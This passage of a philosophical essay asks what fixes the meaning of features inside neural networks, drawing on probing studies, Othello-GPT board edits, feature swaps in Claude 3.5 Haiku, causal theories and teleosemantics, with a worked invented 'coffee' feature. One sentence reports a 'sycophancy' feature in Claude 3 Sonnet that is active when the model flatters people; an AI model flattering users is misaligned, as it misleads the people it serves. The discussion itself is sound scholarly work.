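This defence doesn't cover conflicting explanations that serve the same purpose. Méloux and colleagues held the purpose fixed and still found equally good explanations that conflicted. When Mahale compared only circuits scored by the same method, 59% of the pairs still disagreed, so the disagreement isn't only due to analysts using different scoring methods, which arguably amount to different goals. When explanations are equally good, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. A researcher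 who picks the one she finds easiest to understand is adding a preference of her own that the network doesn't justify.

The more serious difficulty is that $D$ measures how inaccurately an explanation describes the network, while a theory of meaning has to explain when a feature misrepresents the text. A researcher who wants to stop a model from mentioning coffee will call the coffee feature's activity on "coffin" a misfire, but one who is studying how the model spells will call it a success, and they can't use any value of $L$ to decide who is right.

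If the researchers' purposes decide what the feature means, its meaning again depends on a reader outside the network. The feature then misrepresents "coffin" for one researcher but not for the other, and if nobody is studying the network, it is neither right nor wrong about the word. An engineer may accept this, just as nobody minds that a knot in a handkerchief means "buy milk" only to its owner. Dennett can't, because his strategy has to work for people too. A researcher's wish to stop a model from mentioning coffee is itself about coffee. If the wish were about coffee only because of somebody else's purposes, those purposes would need the same explanation, and the regress would start again.

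## Meaning fixed by what the rest of the network does with a feature

A network uses its own features, whether or not anyone is studying it. When the coffee feature is active, later layers multiply its value by their weights and add the result to other sums, which changes the word that the network produces next. In philosophy, a representation's consumer is the part of a system that takes in the representation and acts on it. If the coffee feature means "coffee" because of what its consumers do with it, then it has a reader inside the network that only does arithmetic and doesn't have to know what coffee is.

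Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use and usability* that talk of a "user" doesn't bring the homunculus back, because by a user they mean only a process or entity that receives a representation and performs some task. A mouse finding its way home is a user of the map in its brain, and a brain area can be a user of the signals it gets from another. A scientist who reads those signals is also a user, but the mouse and its brain areas would still be users without her. A user in this sense needs a task but no understanding, which is what Dennett wanted. This leaves open where the task comes from.

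### Information, format and use

Baker and colleagues distinguish several things people may mean when they call an internal state a representation. The state carries information about something if the two are statistically dependent. The information is useful if it bears on the system's goals, and it is in a usable format if downstream parts can extract it. Finally, the system uses the state if the state causally affects what happens downstream.

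A state can have some of these properties without the others. A rat's brain may carry information about the texture of a maze's walls that doesn't help the rat find the cheese. The signals that leave the retina carry useful information about which object is in view, but the brain needs many more stages of processing to identify the object. A state could also carry useful information in a convenient format and still affect nothing.

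Carrying information about something is too common to be enough for representing it. By that standard, a person's heart rate would represent how excited she is. The standard would also make misrepresentation impossible. Suppose an area of the brain responds to faces and, in the same way, to electrical sockets that look like faces. If it represents whatever it carries information about, it represents "face or face-like socket", and neither response is a mistake. Baker and colleagues point out that we can call the response to the socket a mistake once we assume that the area's task is to recognise other people.

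Whether a format is usable depends on who or what is reading it. Only someone with the key can read an encrypted file. In the earlier board-game example, a reader that could multiply two numbers could recover the piece's colour, but a linear probe could not.

Many scientists care about whether a system uses a representation but can only show that the representation carries information. At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster. Some visitors thought of representations as states that a system uses, but published weaker claims. None reported publishing stronger claims than they believed.

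### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe tests whether a network contains certain information, and a very simple probe also tests whether that information is in a convenient format. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* how a probe can mislead. If a network only kept a record of the moves in a board game, a complex probe that had learned the rules could use the record to work out where every piece stands. The probe would then be computing the positions itself, much as the unrestricted alignment maps carried out the algorithms they were meant to find.

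*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that brains and neural networks often carry information they don't use. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Ravichander and colleagues (2021) found that language models encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. Elazar and colleagues (2021) found that how accurately a probe can decode a property is not a reliable guide to how much that property matters for the model's behaviour. Training penalises wrong outputs but not superfluous activity, so some unused information is to be expected.

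### Harding's conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out what a researcher should show before claiming that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to get the property wrong.

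Most philosophers of cognitive science would accept something like these conditions. Harding doesn't present them as a complete theory, and her main contribution is to say how to test them.

She divides the network at the layer in question into an upstream system, which produces the activations, and a downstream system, which turns them into an output. Information is easy to test: train a probe and see whether it succeeds on new inputs. Use is harder, because nobody knows how the downstream system extracts the property. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for it. She considers every successful probe that works in a way the downstream system plausibly could, which might mean every small linear one. An intervention $a$ on the activations $h$ ablates the property $Z$ if, for each such probe $g_Z$,

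$$H\big(g_Z(a(h))\big) > H\big(g_Z(h)\big).$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures how uncertain the probe's prediction is. The entropy is about 0.08 bits if a probe gives "singular" a probability of 99% and "plural" 1%, and 1 bit if it gives each 50%. The intervention must also leave the predictions of probes for all other properties roughly unchanged.

The system used the information if ablating it worsens the output in the expected way. Suppose a model has read "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If erasing the subject's number changes this to 50% each, the model was using the number. If the model switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were" instead, the intervention probably damaged something related to tense, so the result is not evidence about number.

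To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, while changing as little else as possible. If BERT then becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word. Researchers can therefore test for misrepresentation, but only on a task where some outputs are better than others.

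Harding uses her conditions to criticise a popular way of ablating a property, iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Elazar and colleagues used. Researchers train a linear probe for the property, delete the directions it reads, and repeat the process on what is left until no linear probe succeeds. She objects that a non-linear probe may still succeed afterwards, and that the downstream system may be non-linear too. The deletion can also destroy information about other properties.

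Deleting the direction for one property can easily change another, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, the direction for the subject's grammatical number lies along the first, and the verb is in the past tense when $0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2$ is positive and in the present otherwise. For the activation $(2, -1)$, the sum is $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, so the verb is in the past tense. Deleting the number direction sets $h_1$ to zero, which changes the sum to $-0.8$ and the verb to the present tense. Two properties interfere like this unless their directions are at right angles, and superposition makes that impossible for many of them.

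Collateral damage makes a property look more important than it is, while leftover non-linear information makes it look less important. Elazar and colleagues compared their deletions with deletions of random directions, which helps account for the collateral damage but not the leftover information. Harding still regards INLP as a source of coarse evidence.

### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

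Goldstein and Levinstein's imaginary record-keeper is based on a real network. Othello is played on a board of 64 squares with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player who puts down a disc flips any of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's own, and a move is legal only if it flips something. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), it has eight layers with 512-dimensional activations and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", with no information about a board or the rules. Over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal.

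Li and colleagues used non-linear probes to read the state of the board from the activations, getting as few as 1.7% of the squares wrong. They then changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different board. The network's moves changed to ones legal on the edited board, even when no legal game could produce that board. This change would be unexpected in a network that only kept a record of moves.

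Linear probes did poorly at reading the Othello board from the network, which suggested that the network stored it in a complicated format. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) traced the problem to the probes' labels. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" never got above 75% accuracy, but probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6%, where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that these labels suit the network's task better because it has to predict both players' moves. The rule for flipping discs is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours".

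Nanda and colleagues edited the network's representation of the board by adding a vector to the activations at every layer, in the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". Suppose a row contains a black disc, then two white ones, then an empty square, and it is black's turn. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white discs. If the edit changes the black disc to "yours", meaning white, the move traps nothing, and a network that uses the edited board should stop predicting it.

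They tried this on 1,000 positions and counted the network's errors relative to the edited board, both illegal moves it suggested and legal ones it missed. The edit reduced the average from 2.72 errors per position to 0.10. Erasing a disc instead of flipping it reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

Comparing the edits across turns also shows that "mine" is a better label than "black". A single position can't show this, because making a white disc "mine" on black's turn is the same as making it black. But the same vector turns a disc black when it is black's turn and white when it is white's, whereas a vector that meant "black" would turn it black on every turn. So the later layers use the direction as information about whether the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is.

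Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions", and suspect that what counts as a natural feature may be in the eye of the beholder. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron could be described as representing distance non-linearly or squared distance linearly. I think we can choose between these descriptions better by looking at the neuron's consumers, the later layers that use its value, than by leaving the choice to the beholder. If the next layer divides by that value, as Newton's law requires, then the network is working with squared distance.

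Later studies have mostly strengthened the case for the board:

- *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a baseline that assumes that no disc ever flips. The linear probe for black and white did worse than this baseline. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, so the network really does keep track of the flips.
- Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features.
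- *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report, presents evidence that the network works out the board with many independent rules, each for a small part of it. These are about as close to Dennett's stupid homunculi as one could hope to find.

*MetaOthello* (2026) describes networks that learned more than one version of Othello. The directions that a probe found for the classic version also worked for editing the networks' representation of the board in another version, even when the two versions' directions were only moderately similar. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the probe has found the exact direction the network uses. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that Othello models retrained on small amounts of data from new tasks didn't rely on their representation of the board to generalise. The parts of the networks that use this representation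 seem to be specialised for legal moves.

### Swapping features in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes similar experiments on a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers first built a more readable replacement for parts of the model, with 30 million features. They used it to graph which features influence which others on a given prompt, then tested the graph by intervening on the original model.

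In one prompt, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answers "Austin", and the graph suggests that it reaches this answer partly through features for Texas. Lindsey and colleagues collected features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

They also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot". Since features from an English prompt had the right effects in French and Chinese, a label such as "the English word *opposite*" would be too narrow. The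 synonym swap began to work only at about four times the features' natural strength, and the reported experiment used six times.

Harding objects in general to borrowing activations from another input, because doing so assumes the network represented that input correctly. The assumption is reasonable for the Oakland prompt, since the model gets the answer right. But the swap doesn't show that the features mean "California" rather than "the state whose capital is Sacramento". Evidence that the features also help with other questions, such as which ocean the state borders, would help separate the two. The more kinds of later computation use a feature, the fewer labels fit it.

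An example of this is an addition feature that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It is also active in a table of astronomical measurements and in the middle of certain academic citations. Someone who saw only these texts might well label it "technical documents with numbers". In one of the citations, to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model is about to produce the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is $1959 + 36 = 1995$. The feature promotes numbers ending in 5 through the features after it, which helps the model produce the correct year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

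To determine a feature's content, we need to look at more than the word it promotes. Given the expression $(4 + 5) \times 3$, the model activates features for "4 + 5", which push it towards saying "9". But other features indicate that there is more to calculate, and when those are active, the "4 + 5" features also help to produce 27. The label "the sum of 4 and 5" explains both effects, while "say 9" fits only the first.

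Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels before they measured the effects of the interventions, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. But they report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes.

### The coffee feature's downstream weights

The invented coffee feature has a value $z$ of 1.5 on "coffee", 0.6 on "coffin" and 0 on "tea". Suppose it has only one consumer, which adds $2z$ to the score of "cup" as a possible next word. A higher score makes a word more likely. The score rises by 3 after "coffee" and by 1.2 after "coffin". Nothing in this network depends on spelling, so "word beginning with *cof*" would be a strange label, and the rise after "coffin" looks like a mistake about drinks. If the only consumer instead raised the score of the letter C when somebody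 asks how a word begins, the spelling label would be better, and the activity on "coffin" would be correct.

These two networks could have the same activations in the layer that contains the feature, so no probe of that layer could distinguish them, but their downstream weights differ. The real coffee feature that Ronge and colleagues studied resembles the spelling case, because turning it down made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin".

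Most features have more than one consumer, however. Let $c$ be 1 if the text is about a funeral and 0 if it isn't, and suppose the next layer calculates

$$\text{cup} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2z - 2c), \qquad \text{grave} = \mathrm{ReLU}(z + 2c - 2).$$

| Text | $z$ | $c$ | Score for "cup" | Score for "grave" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee at breakfast | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| coffin at a funeral | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
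| coffin in a carpenter's shop | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| coffee at a funeral | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Even though we now know every weight, both labels still fit. The next layer may be using the feature to detect the letters *cof* and context to determine the rest, or it may be using the feature to detect coffee, with the term $-2c$ correcting the misfires.

Harding's test for misrepresentation doesn't settle this, because its results differ between the two contexts. If the feature means "coffee", its value on "coffin" should have been 0. Setting it to 0 in the carpenter's shop lowers "cup" from 1.2 to 0, which improves the output and suggests that the feature had misfired. But setting it to 0 at the funeral lowers "grave" from 0.6 to 0, which makes the output worse, so there the network was relying on the supposed misfire. We could decide by asking which kind of text is more common, but that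 depends on which body of text we count, and the weights don't determine that choice.

When the input is about coffee at a funeral, the network wrongly prefers "grave" to "cup", although the feature is correct under either label. Baker and colleagues call this kind of error misuse. Their example is someone wearing prism glasses that shift the visual scene to one side. Her visual system still has the information about where a cup is, but she reaches for the wrong place. So even a clear error in the output doesn't show that a feature misrepresented anything, because the fault may lie with the consumer.

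### Looking in both directions

Perhaps consumers were only ever supposed to fix part of a feature's content. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) divides the main ideas about what fixes content into information principles and use principles. On information principles, a state's content depends on what it correlates with upstream, and on use principles, it depends on the processing and behaviour the state leads to downstream. Information principles work well for perception, where an edge in view makes an edge-detecting neuron fire, but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use principles handle those concepts better but often leave the content indeterminate, so philosophers increasingly combine the two.

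Interpretability researchers also combine evidence about information with evidence about use, which gives better labels than either source alone. With Othello-GPT, a probe supplied the first kind of evidence and interventions added the second. Similarly, the texts that activate the addition feature seem unrelated until one knows what the feature promotes. But Chalmers warns against labels based on behaviour. Claude 3 Sonnet has a "sycophancy" feature that is active when the model flatters people. A person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy or even having the concept, so the feature may help cause the model's flattery without representing flattery.

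Combining the two still leaves a feature's meaning indeterminate. Frogs have a brain area that responds to small, dark, moving spots and makes the frog snap at them. The area represents small moving objects if we go by what activates it, but food if we go by what the frog does next. Baker and colleagues note that scientists have known about this mechanism for decades and still disagree about what it represents. Considering both what activates the area and what it causes gives them two candidates, and they need a further reason to choose between them. The coffee feature has the same problem, because both its inputs and its effects involve coffee and coffins.

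### Relevance and role

Interventions are also less straightforward than they look. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance to a behaviour from its causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, while its causal role is the job it does. A stroke and a hallucinated worm might both affect whether a frog snaps, but only the hallucination would do so through what the frog's brain represents.

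Relevance can be hard to detect because other parts of a system sometimes compensate for a damaged one. Hu and colleagues cite work by Rushing and Nanda (2024), who removed attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) from language models and found that later components partly compensated, to a degree that varied with the input. Something similar may happen in Othello-GPT. Editing a single layer had some effect, but Nanda and colleagues had to edit enough layers before the moves changed reliably. They suggest either that the network repairs the board or that later layers still have access to the unedited version. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which many layers write on and read from the same scratch paper, so one has to change several entries to control the result.

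An intervention can also exaggerate a component's importance. Zebra finches stop singing properly as soon as researchers silence a certain brain region, but the song recovers if they destroy the region permanently. Suddenly silencing the region apparently disrupts other circuits that can work without it.

When we remove a feature, a backup may take over. I don't think this compensation is a serious objection to the idea that a feature's meaning is fixed by how later layers use it. Those layers may still have been using the feature before we removed it, just as a company uses its accountant even if a colleague could stand in. But compensation is a reason not to infer too much from one ablation. Harding suggests looking at how an intervention changes the next layer's predictions, before later layers can compensate. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to say in advance what operation a component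 performs and to predict which downstream quantities should and should not change.

A successful intervention on a feature is not enough to establish the feature's role. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing its representation of the board late in the game still reduces the errors from 1.99 to 0.11 per position. The representation therefore affects the moves at that stage, but it can't simply be the input from which the network calculates them. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may have several circuits for finding legal moves, or that it makes a rough prediction early and later refines it using the board.

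### Where the effects end

A feature's effects in a language model eventually reach an output token such as "cup". That token is about cups because people use it that way. If the coffee feature is about coffee only because it leads to tokens that people read as being about coffee, then its meaning still depends on a reader, who now interprets the network's output instead of the feature itself.

The same worry applies to Othello-GPT. A building could have 64 lamps, each red, green or off, and two caretakers who take turns switching them on according to rules with the same structure as Othello's. A network trained on a list of their actions could be identical to Othello-GPT. As with the multiplying machine's seats and rolls, what the later layers do with the "mine" direction doesn't make it about discs rather than lamps.

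Harding avoids the problem by stipulating the task and concentrating on properties of text, such as whether a word is a noun. This is a fair restriction. A feature for words beginning with *cof*, or for the word "coffee", needs nothing beyond tokens, but a feature for the drink needs more. Someone still has to stipulate the task, however. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that a general account of representation should not be relative to a task at all, and it also drops the condition about misrepresentation. But without the possibility of error, it is hard to see what would distinguish a feature for coffee from one for coffee and coffins.

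Another reply is that a language model can inherit meanings from people. Chalmers thinks it is a tricky question whether a model's states are about words or also about the world, but he notes that models use a language that already has meanings, and arguably inherit them. Similarly, someone who has never been near California can think about the Golden Gate Bridge because she learned the name from others. If networks inherit meanings in the same way, their features have contents without anyone having to read the features. But the thoughts of the people they inherit from must get their meaning from somewhere else, so this reply can't be the whole of Dennett's answer.

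A feature's effects also needn't end in tokens. Harding mentions "long-armed" roles, which extend beyond the model. Suppose we connect the coffee feature to a machine that pours a coffee whenever the feature's value is above 0.5. The feature's effects now end in coffee, and nobody has to read anything along the way. But someone who types "coffin" also gets a coffee, because the feature's value is then 0.6. We would like to call this a mistake, but we can't tell from the wiring that it is one, because the machine has done exactly what its connections make it do. It would help to know why the connections are there. If they survived because people who typed "coffee" were glad of the result, and not because people who typed "coffin" were, that would be a reason to count the coffee poured for "coffin" as an error.

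## Meaning fixed by causes and by training history

Several philosophers think that a state's content depends on what causes the state or on why it exists. One such fact is whether the coffee machine's connections survived because of the people who typed "coffee". Nobody can tell this from the wiring, because it is a fact about the past.

### Dogs, horses and the word "or"

According to the crude causal theory, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, states of type R represent things of type C if and only if Cs cause Rs. If dogs cause a certain state in a man's head, that state means "dog". The theory needs no homunculus, because a dog can cause the state whether or not anyone interprets it.

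If the man sees a horse on a dark night and takes it for a dog, the horse has caused his "dog" state. The state then means "dog or horse" under the rule, so he was right. Every apparent mistake adds its cause to the content, which makes mistakes impossible. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because logicians call an "or" statement a disjunction.

The problem also arises when nobody makes a mistake. In the encyclopedia's example, Mick's talk about his childhood dog reminds Scott of his childhood cat. The theory then implies that Scott's "cat" state means something like "cats or talk of pet dogs".

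Applied to the invented coffee feature, the crude theory gives the content "coffee or coffin", so the feature could never misfire.

Fodor proposed a solution called asymmetric dependence in 1987 and refined it in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. Horses cause "dog" states only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing these states, horses would stop causing them too, but dogs would still cause them even if horses didn't, so the state means "dog".

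One can test this in a network by changing the weights. The coffee feature's value is $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2 - 1.0)$, and the weighted sum $0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2$ is 2.5 for "coffee" and 1.6 for "coffin". Raising the threshold from 1.0 to 2.0 turns the feature off for "coffin" but not for "coffee", and raising it to 2.6 turns it off for both. No threshold turns it off for "coffee" alone, so the response to "coffin" seems to depend on the response to "coffee", as Fodor's account requires.

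But if we change the weights from $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ to $(0,\ 1)$ and the threshold to 1.6, the response to "coffee" disappears and the response to "coffin" remains. "Coffee", with activations $(2.0,\ 1.5)$, gives $1.5 - 1.6 = -0.1$, which ReLU turns into 0, while "coffin", with $(0.5,\ 2.0)$, gives $2.0 - 1.6 = 0.4$. Which response depends on the other therefore varies with the changes we consider, and Fodor needs a reason to prefer some changes to others. He also restricts his theory to "intact" perceivers, presumably people whose senses are working properly, so he needs an account of what working properly is.

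### What the frog's eye is for

Biologists have such an account. On the selected-effects view, a part's function is whatever past parts of its type did that led natural selection to preserve them, so nobody has to decide what the part is for. A heart pumps blood and also thumps, but only pumping is its function. Hearts still exist because past hearts kept their owners alive by pumping, while the thumping was a side effect. A heart that can no longer pump still has that function but fails to perform it.

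Teleosemantics uses functions of this kind to explain content. Its standard example is the frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. In a pond these are usually flies, but a frog will also snap at a pellet an experimenter flicks past. On the crude causal theory, the frog's visual state means "fly or pellet". A defender of teleosemantics can reply that catching flies, not pellets, helped ancestral frogs survive, so only flies explain why frogs have this mechanism. Snapping at a pellet is therefore a mistake, even if the frog never finds out.

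It is harder to say exactly what the frog's state means. For Ruth Millikan, who helped found teleosemantics in 1984, that depends on the state's consumer, which here is the system that makes the frog snap. That system did its job of feeding the frog only when there was food where the frog snapped, so the state means "frog food". Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, likewise holds that the behaviour of the monkeys that respond to an alarm call determines what the call means.

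One advantage of explaining a signal's meaning by how its consumer responds is that even an unreliable signal can have a definite meaning. Beavers slap their tails on the water to warn other beavers, which dive for cover. Even if most splashes were false alarms, a splash could mean "danger", because diving has helped only when there was danger.

Fred Dretske and Karen Neander instead explain a state's meaning by its producer, the mechanism that generates it. For Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier summarises Neander's 2017 theory as the claim that a simple perceptual state means F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. A fly's size, darkness and movement can affect a frog's eye, but its food value can't. So on Neander's theory the frog's state is about something small, dark and moving, and a frog that snaps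 at a pellet has perceived it correctly even though it isn't food.

Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu to show what is odd about Millikan's view. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill each morning to watch the sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory the brain state means "no snorf here", even though a kimu would approach a group of snorf if there were a red flag among them. Millikan accepts this result and replies that what a state represents needn't be what causes it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could never represent anything as nutritious, because nutrition isn't visible.

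The two approaches differ on the coffee feature in the same way. If the producer determines the meaning, the feature's function is to respond to whatever in the text activates it, which may well be the letters *cof*. If the meaning depends on a consumer that makes "cup" more likely, the feature means "coffee", because "cup" was a good prediction when the text was about coffee.

Teleosemantics therefore allows for error but doesn't specify exactly which content a state has. Philosophers have tried to fix this since 1990, and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports that the consensus seems to be that nobody has succeeded. Frances Egan similarly argues, in a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, that neither information nor function picks out contents as specific as those we assume mental representations have.

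### Functions that come from learning

Natural selection can't have given anyone a state for representing coffee vans or traffic lights, so most defenders of teleosemantics let learning create functions as well. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that an outcome can count as a function because learning from feedback has stabilised it. Suppose a girl learns to run outside when she hears a certain chime, because doing so has got her ice cream. The state that the chime produces in her now has the function of indicating the ice-cream van, and if a neighbour's phone sets it off, it misrepresents. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) cites Shea for the view that learning may be enough to create such functions without natural selection.

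Dretske had another reason to bring in learning. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down into mud, away from oxygen that would kill them. If somebody uses a bar magnet to lead one upwards to its death, it is unclear whether the bacterium has misrepresented where the mud is or correctly represented the direction of the magnetic field. Natural selection doesn't settle this, because it favoured the magnets both for following the field and for finding mud that way. Dretske suggested that the difficulty disappears for a creature that can keep learning new signs of the same thing. Such a creature has no fixed list of signs, so its state can't just mean "one of the signs on this list".

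Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, and the list of cases a person learned from is then complete. A neural network's list is complete much sooner, when training stops. Only finitely many passages ever shaped the coffee feature, so one can ask why the feature doesn't just mean "a passage from this list".

### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent. A language model receives a text $x_t$, predicts the next token, and then changes all its weights slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token, $y_t$, more likely:

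$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_t;\,x_t,\,y_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the list of all the weights after $t$ steps, and the loss $\ell$ measures how bad the prediction was. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ shows how quickly the loss would rise if each weight increased, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The small number $\eta$ (eta) sets the size of the step.

Take the weight $v$ that connects the coffee feature to the score for "cup". With the usual loss for language models, the rule changes it by

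$$\Delta v = \eta\,(a - p)\,z,$$

where $z$ is the feature's value, $p$ is the probability that the model gave to "cup", and $a$ is 1 if "cup" really came next and 0 otherwise. Let $\eta$ be 0.1 and $p$ be 0.2. If the feature has a value of 1.5 on "coffee" and "cup" comes next, $v$ rises by $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 1.5 = 0.12$. If it has a value of 0.6 on "coffin" and "lid" comes next, $v$ falls by $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.012$. The connection grows if activity in the feature tends to come before "cup" more often than the model expects.

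This resembles natural selection in that the connection has its strength because of what it contributes to the predictions. The producer and the consumer also adapt to each other, as Millikan supposes they do in animals. The rule changes the weights that produce the feature by an amount that depends on $v$, and therefore on how the consumer uses the feature.

Gradient descent, however, looks more like foresight than selection. Evolution works on a population of variants, which leave more or fewer copies of themselves, whereas gradient descent calculates what a small change to a single network would do. The formula for $\Delta v$ doesn't contain $v$, so gradient descent can strengthen a connection that starts at zero and has never had any effect.

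The comparison works better for why a connection stays than for how it begins. Once $v$ is well above zero, it affects every prediction in which the feature is active, and if those effects made the predictions worse, later updates would shrink $v$. The encyclopedia mentions Justin Garson's proposal that selection can happen even without copying, as long as some things last longer than others because of what they do. Gradient descent counts as selection by that standard.

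A feature can be readable without having a function. Heap and colleagues found a readable feature for the word "papers" in an untrained network. Training had not selected that feature for any function, so it has no content according to teleosemantics, which seems right. Features from sparse autoencoders raise a further difficulty, because the model's training changed the model's weights, not the autoencoder's dictionary. If a feature appears when the autoencoder is trained with one random seed but not with another, the model's training may not have selected it at all.

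One might also object that a lower loss doesn't benefit the network. In a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière require that carrying the information helped the system persist or reproduce. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects their use of teleosemantics and holds that only organisms can connect with the world in the relevant way, because their encounters with it matter to them. But a heart doesn't benefit from pumping either, and pumping is still its function. If the problem is that the whole network has nothing at stake, that is a good reason to doubt that it cares about coffee but a weaker reason to doubt that its states have functions.

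### Two contents with one history

Even if gradient descent is selection of the right kind, it can't distinguish between contents that coincide on all the training data. Imagine two laboratories that start with the same random weights and the same list of words. One wants a feature for coffee and the other wants a feature for words beginning with *cof*. To keep the sums short, suppose each lab trains the feature directly, with a target $y$ of 1 for words that should activate it and 0 for the rest. Leave out the threshold and ReLU, so that the output is $u = w \cdot h$, where $w$ is the pair of weights and $h$ the pair of activations. If the loss is half the squared error, the update is

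$$\Delta w = \eta\,(y - u)\,h.$$

Both labs start at $w = (0,\ 0)$ with $\eta = 0.1$, and the first word is "coffee". It is about coffee and begins with *cof*, so both labs set the target to 1 and change $w$ to $0.1 \times (2.0,\ 1.5) = (0.2,\ 0.15)$. Both set the target to 0 for "tea" and "copy". If the labs have the same weights before a step and use the same word and target, they have the same weights after it. Since they started with the same weights, their weights match at every step, and their features end up identical, with identical histories of updates.

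The two labs' weights would have differed if "coffin" had been on the list. If it had come second, the output would have been $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 2.0 = 0.4$. The coffee lab, with a target of 0, would have changed the weights by $(-0.02,\ -0.08)$, and the spelling lab, with a target of 1, by $(0.03,\ 0.12)$.

If the history of updates fixes a feature's content, the two features must have the same content, whatever the labs intended. If the labs' intentions make the contents differ, then the contents come from people outside the network, as they did for the theatre manager and the baker. Most features in a language model couldn't get their content this way, because nobody sets a target for them.

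The argument applies only to contents that always occurred together during training. The word "coffin" appears often in real training data, so the feature's history helps with a question that the finished weights left open. The feature's activity on "coffin" helped in the funeral text and did harm in the carpenter's shop text, and the weights didn't determine which counted for more. Under teleosemantics, the texts that count are the ones that shaped the feature. If nine in ten uses of "coffin" in the training data were about funerals, the activity on "coffin" was mostly useful, and "coffee" is a poor label for the feature.

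But no finite set of texts can distinguish every pair of contents. "Coffee", "coffee, or a drink that somebody will invent in 2040" and Loewer's list of passages all match the same texts in the set.

### Explanation and simplicity

One reply is that two properties can coincide without explaining the same things. Elliott Sober's example is a toy that sorts balls by letting the small ones fall through holes. If all the small balls happen to be green, the green ones reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. Similarly, "cup" often follows "coffee" because people drink coffee from cups, not because of the letters *cof*. The future drink and the list of passages don't explain the pattern either, so this reply rules out the least plausible candidates.

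It helps less with the serious ones. If people had called coffee "brell", the feature could not have arisen in its present form, because the network receives only tokens. So a full explanation of why training kept the feature mentions both the word and the drink. The same problem arises with the frog. It got fed because there was a fly and also because light from the fly reached its eye. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that Millikan's theory gives any clear reason to leave the light out of the content.

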